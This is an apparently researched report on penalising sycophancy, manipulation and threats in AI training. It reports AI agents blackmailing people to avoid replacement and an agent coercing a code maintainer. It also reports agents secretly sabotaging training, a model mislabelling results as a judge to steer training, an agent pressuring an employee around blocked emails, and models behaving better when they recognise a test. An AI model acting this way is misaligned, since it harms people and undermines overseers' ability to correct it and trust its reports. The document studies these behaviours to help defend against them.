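| False premises | 88 → 16 | 90 → 18 | 90 → 10 |
| Questions with no correct answer | 89 → 29 | 86 → 32 | 80 → 25 |

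Accuracy also improved, with Llama's rising from 44.8 to 64.5 per cent on general knowledge questions with misleading hints. The results were more modest on another measure in the same study. Training corrected an average of 54 per cent of previously sycophantic answers for Llama, 36 per cent for Qwen and 30 per cent for Gemma.

Letting the model set its own resistance is risky if developers also train it on user ratings. The chatbot that targeted susceptible users also adapted to cues about each user. If the component that chooses the weights learned from the same ratings, it could learn to lower the penalty for agreeing specifically with susceptible users.

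### When the user is right

A penalty on agreement should not make a chatbot contradict users who are right. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, so their penalty requires knowing which beliefs are false. Suppose a designer applies it to every prompt, and a user makes a true claim. The original model agrees with the claim 70 per cent of the time, and agreement earns one point more than disagreement. At β = 3, training without the penalty would raise agreement to 98 per cent. A penalty of 1 would keep it at 70 per cent, so the chatbot would wrongly disagree in three conversations out of ten.

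Mohsin and colleagues' agreement penalty has a similar flaw, because it applies even when the evidence supports the user. Suppose every part of the reward has a weight of 1 and the question is about an opinion. Pressure resistance then counts twice, because it takes over the weight of factual correctness. A clear answer in the user's favour earns 2 for resistance and 1 for fidelity, and loses 1 for agreement, for a total of 2. A vague answer that neither supports nor contradicts the user also earns 2 if it avoids the phrases the hedge detector flags. The reward therefore doesn't favour the clear answer.

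In their tests, Llama 3.1 did not start contradicting users who were right. On opinion questions where the evidence supported the user, it kept its position 97.3 per cent of the time after training, compared with 94.1 per cent before. However, this measure counts any answer that doesn't clearly contradict the original one as keeping the position, so it wouldn't detect answers that had merely become vaguer.

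Ranaldi and Pucci's results don't cover correct hints, because whenever a question had a known answer, the user's hint was wrong. If the hint were right, their reward could favour a wrong answer over a correct one. With a weight of 0.5 on accuracy and a penalty of 1 for agreement, a correct answer that matched the hint would score −0.5, while a wrong answer that contradicted it would score 0.

Training only on users who are right creates the opposite problem. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model that was trained to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems and learned to confirm wrong ones too. The training data therefore need both users who are right and users who are wrong. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) similarly recommends rewarding truthful disagreement when warranted, without removing supportive behaviour.

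One way to avoid penalising agreement itself is to compare a model's answers to differently worded prompts. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measures how much a model's agreement changes when a prompt's wording pushes it towards or away from a claim. A chatbot that agrees with a user who is right scores well if it would give the same answer to someone who doubted the claim. Instructing models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Asking them to consider what they would answer under the opposite assumption brought sycophancy close to zero in six models, and they still responded to real evidence. This is an instruction rather than a training penalty, but a designer could build the same comparison into the reward.

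### Disagreement that steers

An agreement penalty wouldn't catch the booking chatbot's steering. The user wants to go to New York, and the chatbot questions her plan to avoid admitting that the booking has failed. Shapira and colleagues' measure counts a reply that doesn't endorse her view as no agreement, so it isn't penalised. Ranaldi and Pucci's reward also doesn't penalise an objection once the user has expressed an opinion. A strong agreement penalty could even make this kind of steering score higher than an honest "yes".

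A penalty on false statements would not catch the weather warning either if the weather really is bad. Nor would Bhalla and Gligorić's comparison, which varies what the user seems to believe, because the chatbot could mention the weather to enthusiastic and hesitant travellers alike. A more useful comparison would vary what the chatbot has to gain, by repeating the conversation with a booking tool that works. If the chatbot mentions the weather only when it has an error to hide, the warning is probably a way to steer the user.

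### From flattery to threats

Success in reducing flattery is weak evidence that a method would also reduce threats, because people react differently to the two. People tend to like flattery, so training on their ratings encourages it. They would probably rate an open threat badly unless they were afraid to. The behaviours Williams and colleagues describe include lies, omissions, encouragement and nudges, but no threats. Their tasks gave the chatbot little reason to threaten users, since it had no leverage over them and could win their approval more easily by pleasing them.

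An agreement penalty doesn't apply to threats. An assistant that threatened Maria to keep her from applying for the promotion would be opposing her plan, so its agreement score would be 0. The methods of Mohsin and colleagues and of Ranaldi and Pucci train a chatbot to resist pressure, but the chatbot may still put pressure on somebody else.

There is also little reason to expect the training to carry over to making threats. Resistance to claims of authority didn't reliably extend to emotional appeals, which resemble those claims more than making a threat does. Harmful habits sometimes spread more easily. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, a model that had learned to encourage risky behaviour also lied about bookings, a task it had never trained on. To prevent threats, a designer would therefore need to include them in both the training examples and the tests.

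## Blackmail by AI agents and the training against it

AI agents have made threats in laboratory tests. An agent is a model that can use tools such as email and act without asking a person at each step. In June 2025, Aengus Lynch and others at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published tests in which an agent could blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced. Anthropic has since described how it trained later models not to do this.

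### An agent with leverage

The scenario first drew attention in the system card for Claude 4, a report Anthropic published with the model. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes the card's description, in which the model can read emails implying that the company will soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement is having an extramarital affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes the later study, in which the model threatened to tell an executive's wife and superiors. This is clearly a threat, because going ahead with the shutdown would leave him worse off than if the model had kept quiet.

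The study covered 16 models from several companies. VentureBeat reports that leading models used blackmail in 65 to 96 per cent of runs when they faced both a conflict with the company's goals and the threat of replacement. Claude Opus 4 had the highest rate. Because those runs combined both pressures, the figures don't show how much each contributed.

Models' written reasoning suggests how an assigned goal and the threat of replacement can together lead to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) gives an example from an agent whose assigned goal was to serve American interests. The agent reasoned that being decommissioned would end its ability to do so, and that using the affair was the best way to prevent this. It noted that this "could be considered blackmail", but went ahead because the stakes were high. In the same way, any long-term goal can give an agent a reason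 to resist replacement, even if nobody has told it to protect itself.

### Whether the scenario was too contrived

One objection is that the experiments left the models few other options. Anthropic acknowledged this, emphasising that the tests limited the models' choices to force them to act in certain ways (Fortune, 2025). The researchers replied that models from different companies behaved consistently, which suggested a fundamental risk rather than a quirk of one company's approach. This consistency is good evidence that Anthropic had not simply trained its own model badly, but it does less to address the objection that the tests were contrived, because every model faced the same kind of artificial situation.

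Kutasov and colleagues' own explanation partly supports the objection. They think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as it predicts an AI in such a story would. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. But The Next Web (2026) points out that a model that blackmails someone because it is playing a part still harms that person.

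At least one incident has happened outside an experiment. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a plotting library. After a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to coerce him into reversing the decision. A single case doesn't show how often agents do this.

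### Why a penalty would have had little to act on

Kutasov and colleagues considered whether some part of Claude 4's training had accidentally rewarded blackmail. They concluded that the blackmail arose mainly because nearly all of the training meant to make the model harmless consisted of conversations with a user, without tools. The model had not learned how to behave as an agent with access to a company's email, so it reverted to patterns from its initial training text.

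A penalty on threats would not have closed this gap by itself. Let q be the share of training situations in which a threat could help the model, and t the share of those in which it makes one. The average penalty per conversation is then

λ · q · t

If no training conversation gives the model any leverage, q is 0 and so is the penalty, whatever λ is. This holds even if t is 0.96, as it was for Claude Opus 4 in the test. Suppose instead that one conversation in 100,000 gives the model leverage. In a training run of 50,000 conversations, there is a 62 per cent chance that the model never makes a threat. If it never does, the penalty changes nothing, because this kind of training adjusts the model only in response to what it actually does.

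The designer therefore has to create situations likely to elicit threats. As the penalty succeeds, it leaves fewer bad examples to penalise. If a model misbehaves in 22 per cent of 10,000 such situations, training has 2,200 bad examples, but once the rate has fallen to 1 per cent, it has only 100.

Even slightly more varied training situations can help. Kutasov and colleagues took existing conversations that contained harmful requests and added more varied background instructions and tool descriptions, although the tools were useless for the task. Behaviour in the agent tests improved slightly but significantly faster when the training included these conversations.

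### Training on similar scenarios and on reasons

The researchers first trained on scenarios much like the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of "honeypots", situations that give an AI a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it, such as sabotaging a competing system. They used a judge model to discard every transcript in which the AI chose the unethical option, then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts.

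Every training example showed an AI resisting a temptation very similar to those in the tests, yet the model's average rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. The three tests covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Choosing the transcripts with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF training worked even less well, probably because that model was no better than Claude at judging how an agent should behave in such a situation.

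The researchers then generated new transcripts with extra instructions, such as to work openly within established rules and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. The AI still resisted the bait in the new transcripts, but it more often explained its decision in terms of its values. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

The researchers got a similar benefit from a much smaller dataset in which the AI itself never faces a dilemma. In these "difficult advice" conversations, a user asks Claude what to do when they could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants automated defences to act on a larger part of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the risks and suggests faster ways to get approval, but leaves the decision to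 the people responsible for the grid.

| Training examples added | Size in tokens (pieces of words) | Average misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, bait refused | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, bait refused with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| More honeypots with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

This result depended on a final step, in which the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should think and behave. Without that step, advice on the same subject produced a rate of 19 per cent.

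### How far the training carried over

Training on the test-like scenarios lowered the model's test scores but did not improve its behaviour on a separate automated assessment of a wider range of misconduct. The model trained on difficult advice scored best overall for misaligned behaviour on an older version of that assessment. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training directly on the test is risky because it can hide a problem without solving it.

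Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's released models, followed the same pattern. It was trained on honeypots and reached a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models, which were not trained on honeypots.

The researchers also tried documents that have little to do with blackmail. Before teaching a model to hold conversations, they trained it on invented articles, podcast transcripts and other texts about the constitution, and on stories about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories describe ordinary difficult conversations. The best mixture of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In another experiment, models that behaved better at the start of reinforcement learning continued to behave better than the others throughout it.

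A reduction to blackmail in 19 per cent of runs is strong evidence of transfer, because nothing in the documents resembled the test. The remaining blackmail also shows that written principles were not sufficient at that scale. Anthropic combines the documents with good examples and varied reinforcement learning. *Teaching Claude why*, its shorter account of the same research, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero on this test. Haiku 4.5's zero is less informative than its successors' because it was one of the two released models trained on honeypots.

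### Demonstrations instead of a penalty term

Neither account describes a separate penalty for coercion. Most of the experiments used supervised learning, in which the model learns to imitate good examples. The judge only removed bad transcripts, so the model never received a lower score for making a threat. In the experiment on user feedback, by contrast, vetoed conversations became examples of what not to do.

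Kutasov and colleagues also report using the same prompts in reinforcement learning, with suitable rewards, and seeing similar effects. A lower reward for blackmail acts as a penalty, but they give no formula or weight for it. They don't compare reinforcement learning with the other methods under equal conditions. The evidence favours examples that include reasoning over examples of good behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that either is better than a well-designed penalty.

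In OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training had not covered. The result concerns good behaviour in general, not blackmail in particular.

### Mixed results from other models

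Researchers outside Anthropic have found that teaching principles works less reliably. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment with two open models, using tests of the same kind. Before this training, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved in 67 per cent of runs. Fine-tuning on good examples reduced this to 44 per cent, and training on documents about the principles before the fine-tuning reduced it to 6 per cent. The documents added little for Qwen3-32B, because the examples alone reduced the rate from 51 to 14 per cent, and adding the documents reduced it only to 11.

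The improvement was also easy to undo. When 2 per cent of the fine-tuning examples for Qwen2.5 contradicted the principles, misbehaviour rose from 6 to 31 per cent, still well below the 65 per cent without the documents. With 20 per cent contradictory examples, misbehaviour returned to its original rate. A company that teaches a model not to make threats could lose much of the benefit if a small part of its other training data rewards ruthless behaviour.

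Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model follows rules that it has only read about. They invented a charter for assigning crews to trading ships and left two of its seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. Reading about the charter raised compliance with those two clauses from 19 to 53 per cent in one model and from 26 to 37 per cent in another. The gain shrank when the documents described the clauses without showing anyone applying them. If bans on coercion work the same way, a model may learn not to threaten exposure but be less likely to follow a rule against threatening to withhold a wage. The shipping task is much simpler than working in an office full of people, though, and the researchers expect that leading companies have better methods.

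Asking a model about its principles may not reveal the problem. In the same shipping task, a model that had followed the charter 90 per cent of the time did so only 13 per cent of the time after 2 per cent of its examples favoured profit. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found no benefit on the agent tests from teaching a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model a short constitution that included rules to avoid harm and be honest. Two of the three versions they tried made the model take harmful actions somewhat more often, and the third made little difference. The version that gave reasons for its rules was no better overall than the others.

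This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's result. That constitution based its reasons on loyalty to the United States, telling the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, which is a poor explanation of what is wrong with blackmail. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each version. However, their later experiments do show a danger in relying on principles. After they rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems, the models with a constitution prefaced 92 per cent of their harmful answers with an argument that the rules did not apply. The original model did so for only 34 per cent.

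### What a rate of zero leaves open

A model that sometimes misbehaves can still have a measured rate of zero by chance. Lynch and colleagues ran each model 20 times in most of their 2026 scenarios. If a model never misbehaves in 20 runs, the 95 per cent interval they use still includes true rates of up to about 16 per cent. More runs would narrow that range, but only for the scenario tested.

The blackmail test is also famous, so the initial training data of newer models may include descriptions of it. These models may recognise the test even if they were never trained on it directly. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the test, so those models' data could not have included such descriptions.

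Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) recounts that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail in the original experiments when it reasoned as though the situation was real. Lynch and colleagues report a more direct experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, the model's blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 per cent. The suppression might have had other effects too, but the result suggests that the model's original rate of zero depended partly on its noticing the test.

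Asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested doesn't settle whether that belief explains its good behaviour. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers instructed models to cover up crimes and asked them whether the situation was a test. Claude Sonnet 4 consistently concluded that it was, and GPT 5.2 did so in 7 of 10 runs. But some models took the question itself as a clue that they were being tested, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had behaved well because they expected a test.

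A model that has stopped blackmailing people may also pursue its aims by other means. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* argues that the underlying motive remains and will appear in another form. Existing experiments don't establish that a single motive causes all these behaviours, but Lynch and colleagues did find other kinds of misconduct when they looked for them in 2026 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a training experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. In another simulation, it found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member.

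Some of the misconduct could affect a penalty directly, because it involved models acting as judges. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude models to label whether another AI, which had refused on ethical grounds in every case, had followed its instructions. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86 per cent of the time when told in the prompt that a correct label would train future models not to refuse, and 17 per cent of the time when told that it would have the opposite effect. A more precise definition reduced the first figure to 7 per cent, mostly because the model then declined to give a label. A judge that scores threats might similarly excuse a threat made for a cause it approves of.

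In another simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 believed that its company had published a misleading safety claim. Managers told it to drop the matter, and the system blocked its emails to outsiders. Claude then turned to a junior employee who was afraid of losing her job. It gave her the evidence, kept reminding her what was at stake and helped her word a message to researchers at other companies. It repeatedly told her that she didn't have to act, so a penalty on threats would not have applied. Lynch and colleagues have no reliable automated judge for this kind of pressure, because each step can look reasonable on its own.

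## Measuring harmful influence on real people

When each message in a conversation looks reasonable, a judge that reads the messages may find nothing to penalise. A designer could instead measure what happens to the person, such as whether she changes her mind or parts with money. Penalising these effects would lower the system's score however it caused them, whereas penalising techniques would lower the score for guilt trips and false promises whether or not they worked. Two experiments with real people suggest that this choice matters, because manipulative techniques don't reliably predict how much people change.

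### An experiment with 10,101 people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Google DeepMind, March 2026) tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant faced a decision about public policy, finance or health. The policy questions were real, such as whether police should use live facial recognition. In finance, participants divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but often causes grogginess and a slower one that doesn't.

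Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

- **Cards:** They read short arguments that favoured one option, without using the model.
- **Goal only:** They exchanged at least five messages with a model that had a hidden instruction to promote one option. It also had instructions not to invent facts or deceive anyone.
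- **Told to manipulate:** They talked to a model with the same kind of hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques.

Afterwards they rated their view again. Those who had initially disagreed with the treatment's position "changed sides" if they crossed the midpoint. Those who were neutral or already agreed "strengthened" their view if they moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the treatment's end of the scale, for instance from 60 to 80.

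The researchers also offered participants a chance to act. In the policy studies, people could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they could stake extra money on their chosen strategy, and in health, they could trade some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The groups and products did not exist, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

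The table gives the percentage of participants with each outcome, calculated from the published counts.

| Outcome | Cards | Goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened view | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: changed sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: gave money | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance: changed sides | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: staked money | 52 | 60 | 62 |
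| Health: strengthened view | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health: changed sides | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The largest effect was in finance, where the odds that a participant's view strengthened were 4.8 times as high with the model told to manipulate as with the cards. On policy, both versions of the model changed more views than the cards did and led more people to sign a petition (39 and 40 per cent, compared with 34). The difference in donations was too small to rule out chance. The petition and the campaign group always matched the view the participant ended up with, so signatures and donations measure how willing people were to act on their opinions, not whether they had come to agree with the model.

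### Whether manipulative techniques changed more minds

A judge model checked every reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on people's surroundings, casting doubt on their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 8.8 per cent of replies from the model given only a goal, and in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model told to manipulate. None of the eight is a threat, because the researchers treat coercion as a separate subject.

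Telling the model to manipulate more than tripled the rate of cues, but it made no significant difference to any of the four policy outcomes. Across all three domains, it made a significant difference to only three of the twelve outcomes, one in finance and two in health. The cues may still have worked, because only about 500 people in each condition could have changed sides on policy. With groups of that size, the true gain from manipulation could be anything from slightly below zero to nearly ten percentage points.

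The association with success varied by cue. People changed their views less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their surroundings. No cue was significantly associated with what people did. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear and guilt mainly when a participant was already resisting.

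*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment, in which 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions the model had a hidden aim, either harmful, such as making a lonely user dependent on it, or beneficial. The researchers then applied four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion, but the scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved.

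The policy results suggest roughly what to expect from a penalty that counts cues. Suppose training made the model told to manipulate behave like the one given only a goal. The rate of cues would fall by 71 per cent, so the penalty would appear to have worked. But the share of people who changed sides would fall only from 49 to 46 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the cards, so most of the model's influence would remain.

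Whether that counts as failure depends on the purpose of the penalty. The Google DeepMind researchers distinguish "process harm", which occurs when a system tries to bypass a person's reasoning, from "outcome harm", which follows if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. A count of cues measures process harm. The remaining influence could be legitimate persuasion, since the model with only a goal had instructions not to deceive. But that model also hid that it had a side, which none of the eight cues covers.

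A penalty on effects would penalise the hidden goal whenever it changed people's minds, but it would also penalise good explanations. The researchers suggest that the model was so persuasive in finance partly because a conversation helped people engage with the technical details. The penalty also depends on the baseline. In health, the cards were made to look like reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive. The model with only a goal changed people's minds less often than the cards did in health, by 5 percentage points, but more often in policy, by 15 points. A penalty proportional to this difference would punish the model for its policy conversations and reward it for its health conversations, even though it was promoting one option in both.

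The effects also varied by country. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded significantly differently from those in the UK or the US. A designer who relied on British trials to set a penalty's weight could therefore get it wrong for Indian users.

### What happens in ordinary use

The experiments gave the model a hidden goal, but in everyday use a chatbot can distort a user's judgement without one, by agreeing too readily or taking over decisions the user would rather make. *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, looked for such influence in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from a week in December 2025.

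A transcript rarely reveals what a user truly values, so the researchers mainly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation distorts one of three things:

- **Beliefs about reality:** The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information, for example.
- **Value judgements:** The user lets the assistant decide what is right or who is a good person.
- **Actions:** The user hands over decisions that depend on her values, such as what to write to a partner.

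A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

Severe risks were rare. The most common kind, a risk to people's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would still include 76,000 with this risk. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

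The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018 per cent, users had taken actions that didn't fit their values. Some regretted sending messages the assistant had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, because most people who regret following advice don't return to the same conversation to say so.

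A count of manipulative cues would miss much of this, because the assistant usually distorted beliefs by validating what users already thought, and users often asked for the validation or for a script to follow. But a penalty on the potential for harm would penalise too much. The researchers point out that a doctor has the same potential, because she controls treatment and shapes how patients understand their health. Whether she disempowers a patient depends on how she uses that influence.

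User ratings would not correct the problem. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only where users had made value judgements or taken actions that weren't their own, and the signs of this often included regret. People seem to rate a conversation poorly when they notice the harm, but someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory has no reason to do so. The data can't show how the same users would have rated a better answer.

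The researchers then tested whether an ordinary reward model discourages such replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering the user, and drew up to 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies picked the reply it scored highest. Choosing from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones. This is better than the user ratings would suggest, but it means that stronger training on that reward would leave the behaviour roughly unchanged. The researchers recommend reward models that explicitly take empowerment into account.

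Such a reward model would need a more reliable judge than theirs, which sometimes gave different verdicts on the same advice because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best".

### The three elements in European law

The ban on manipulative systems in the European Union's AI Act depends on both techniques and effects. Under *Article 5*, paragraph 1(a), a system is illegal if it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that all these conditions must hold, and that someone must also have marketed the system, put it into service or used it.

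The first element, the technique, is the easiest to compute during training, because a judge model can read each reply within seconds and score it for false urgency or deception. Google DeepMind's judge was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human labels only 57 per cent of the time on a set of difficult ones. Experts and laypeople also disagreed about many of the difficult cases, so better software alone may not solve this. The word "purposefully" also implies intent, which the text of a reply may not reveal.

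Distorted behaviour is harder to measure. Under the law, the technique must impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". The impairment must be appreciable, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which analyses the European Commission's guidelines. A log can't show what someone would otherwise have decided, and a controlled trial can estimate only the technique's average effect on a group, not its effect on any one person. A trial also doesn't distinguish people whose judgement the system impaired from those who changed their minds for good reasons.

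The third element, significant harm, is the hardest to measure. The European Commission's *Recital 29* describes it as including "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. These usually happen after the conversation, so the log doesn't record them. Researchers also can't ethically cause them in an experiment, which is why the Google DeepMind participants risked only a bonus of a few dollars or pounds. A judge model could only forecast how harmful a decision would be, not measure it.

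A penalty on technique alone is therefore stricter than the law in one respect, because it also applies to manipulation that fails or does little harm. That seems reasonable in training, where a mistaken penalty reduces performance somewhat and nobody faces a fine. The penalty could still miss open threats, because paragraph 1(a) does not mention coercion, and whether a threat counts as "manipulative" depends on how broadly a court reads that word.

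The law also covers systems that have the "objective" of distorting behaviour, even if an attempt fails. A developer can partly check for such an objective without reading any conversations. In the experiments, for instance, the hidden goal was in the model's instructions.

### Why trials cannot score every reply

A designer who penalises effects also has to decide when to measure them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o on British adults' political opinions remained a month later. In two of the studies in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI system's effect on attitudes was 12.9 percentage points straight after the conversation, but only 1.9 points 5 to 10 months later. In another of its studies, which raised money for Save the Children, neither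 the AI system nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

A penalty based on opinions measured right after a conversation would treat lasting and passing changes alike. Measuring later would not always be better, because a person may act before the effect fades. Someone who moves her savings into a risky fund on the day of the conversation can lose them even if she has returned to her old opinion a month later. Other harms, such as dependence on the assistant or regret about a message, may take weeks to appear.

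Training can't wait that long, and it would need too many people. A trial needs over 4,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points when about half of people change sides. Even then, it compares two versions of a model and doesn't show which reply made the difference. Using a real person for each of the 128,000 or so starting situations in the experiments on simulated approval would take almost 13 times as many people as the whole Google DeepMind study.

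Simulated users are much cheaper, but the model may behave differently with them. When the Google DeepMind researchers replaced participants with language models playing people of varying expertise and stubbornness, the share of replies with a cue rose from 8.8 to 22.3 per cent for the model given only a goal, and from 30.3 to 64.5 per cent for the model told to manipulate. The researchers attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants interact. The simulation still ranked the two versions correctly, so it may be useful for comparing models even if it exaggerates how often they manipulate. The simulation doesn't show whether real people would have changed their minds.

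A model could also use the conversation to predict the change in a person's beliefs. Shen and colleagues tested this and found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5 between the predicted and actual changes. Even at 0.5, the predictions account for only a quarter of the variation between people. Some models consistently overestimated the changes and others underestimated them, so the size of the penalty would depend on which model was used.

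The practical option is probably to have a judge score techniques during training and to run trials comparing versions of the model. If the new version used fewer cues but changed just as many minds, either the judge was missing whatever changed them or the persuasion was legitimate. To tell which, the designer would have to study the conversations and talk to the participants.

Participants may not know whether they have been manipulated. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested whether labelling manipulation changes how people respond to it. In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective, and some saw labels that named its tactics and likely hidden incentives as they chatted. Those who saw the labels moved 78 per cent less towards the model's objective than those who did not. They also rated its advice as more biased, which suggests that many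 of the others had mistaken the manipulation for ordinary advice.

The same comparison could help separate manipulation from persuasion. Suppose a conversation moves people by 10 points on average, but by only 2 when they know about the system's tactics and aims. The other 8 points depended on their not knowing, so a designer could penalise only those. A good argument should lose less of its force than manipulation does when the speaker is open about her aims. But a warning can also make people distrust sound advice, so a trial would have to show the same kind of warning on honest conversations and measure how much influence they lost.

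Some people would welcome the influence even after learning about it, just as some welcome a recommender system's effect on their tastes. Some of the hidden aims in Shen and colleagues' experiment were meant to benefit the user, but a scale from 0 to 100 doesn't record whether the user was glad of the change.

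## What optimisation does to an imperfect penalty

An imperfect measure of harmful influence can still be useful for comparing two finished systems. Training on it is riskier, because training searches for replies that score well, including harmful ones that the measure fails to detect. This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary economics, Keith Hoskin reworded it and Marilyn Strathern popularised it.

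### Four replies to one customer

This example and its numbers are invented. A customer asks an insurer's chatbot whether to renew her home insurance, and the chatbot earns a task reward r that depends on how likely she is to renew. It can describe the cover plainly, threaten to report her late payments to a credit agency if she leaves, hint that a good mother wouldn't take the risk, or warn her bluntly and truthfully that her street floods and that an uninsured flood would ruin her. A judge model detects harm d, which differs from the true harm h.

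| Reply | r | h | d | True value, r − h | Training score, r − λd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Open threat | 9 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 − 6λ |
| Subtle guilt appeal | 8 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 8 − λ |
| Blunt true warning | 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 − 2λ |

The warning has the highest true value, but no penalty weight λ makes training select it. Training selects the threat when λ is below 0.2, the guilt appeal when λ is between 0.2 and 3, and the plain answer when λ is above 3.

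The judge misses most of the harm in the guilt appeal, so a moderate penalty replaces one harmful reply with another. Detected harm falls from 6 without a penalty to 1 at λ = 1, an apparent improvement of 83 per cent, but the true value is 3 in both cases. Similarly, when a veto stopped the booking chatbot from lying, it began to talk users out of booking.

The judge also wrongly scores the warning as manipulation because its content is frightening. When the penalty weight is above 3, the chatbot gives the customer the plain answer and doesn't mention the floods. The judge records no harm because it doesn't count omissions.

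If the designer corrects only the missed harm, d for the guilt appeal rises to 5. Training then selects the threat when λ is below about 0.67 and the plain answer when λ is higher, but it still never selects the warning. If she corrects only the false alarm, training selects the warning at any λ above 2. Correcting the false alarm is therefore more useful in this example, and a designer who looked only for undetected manipulation would miss it.

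### Choosing the weight

A good weight keeps every harmful reply below the plain answer and every better honest reply above it. That requires

(extra reward of harmful reply) / (harm detected) < λ < (extra reward of honest reply) / (harm wrongly detected)

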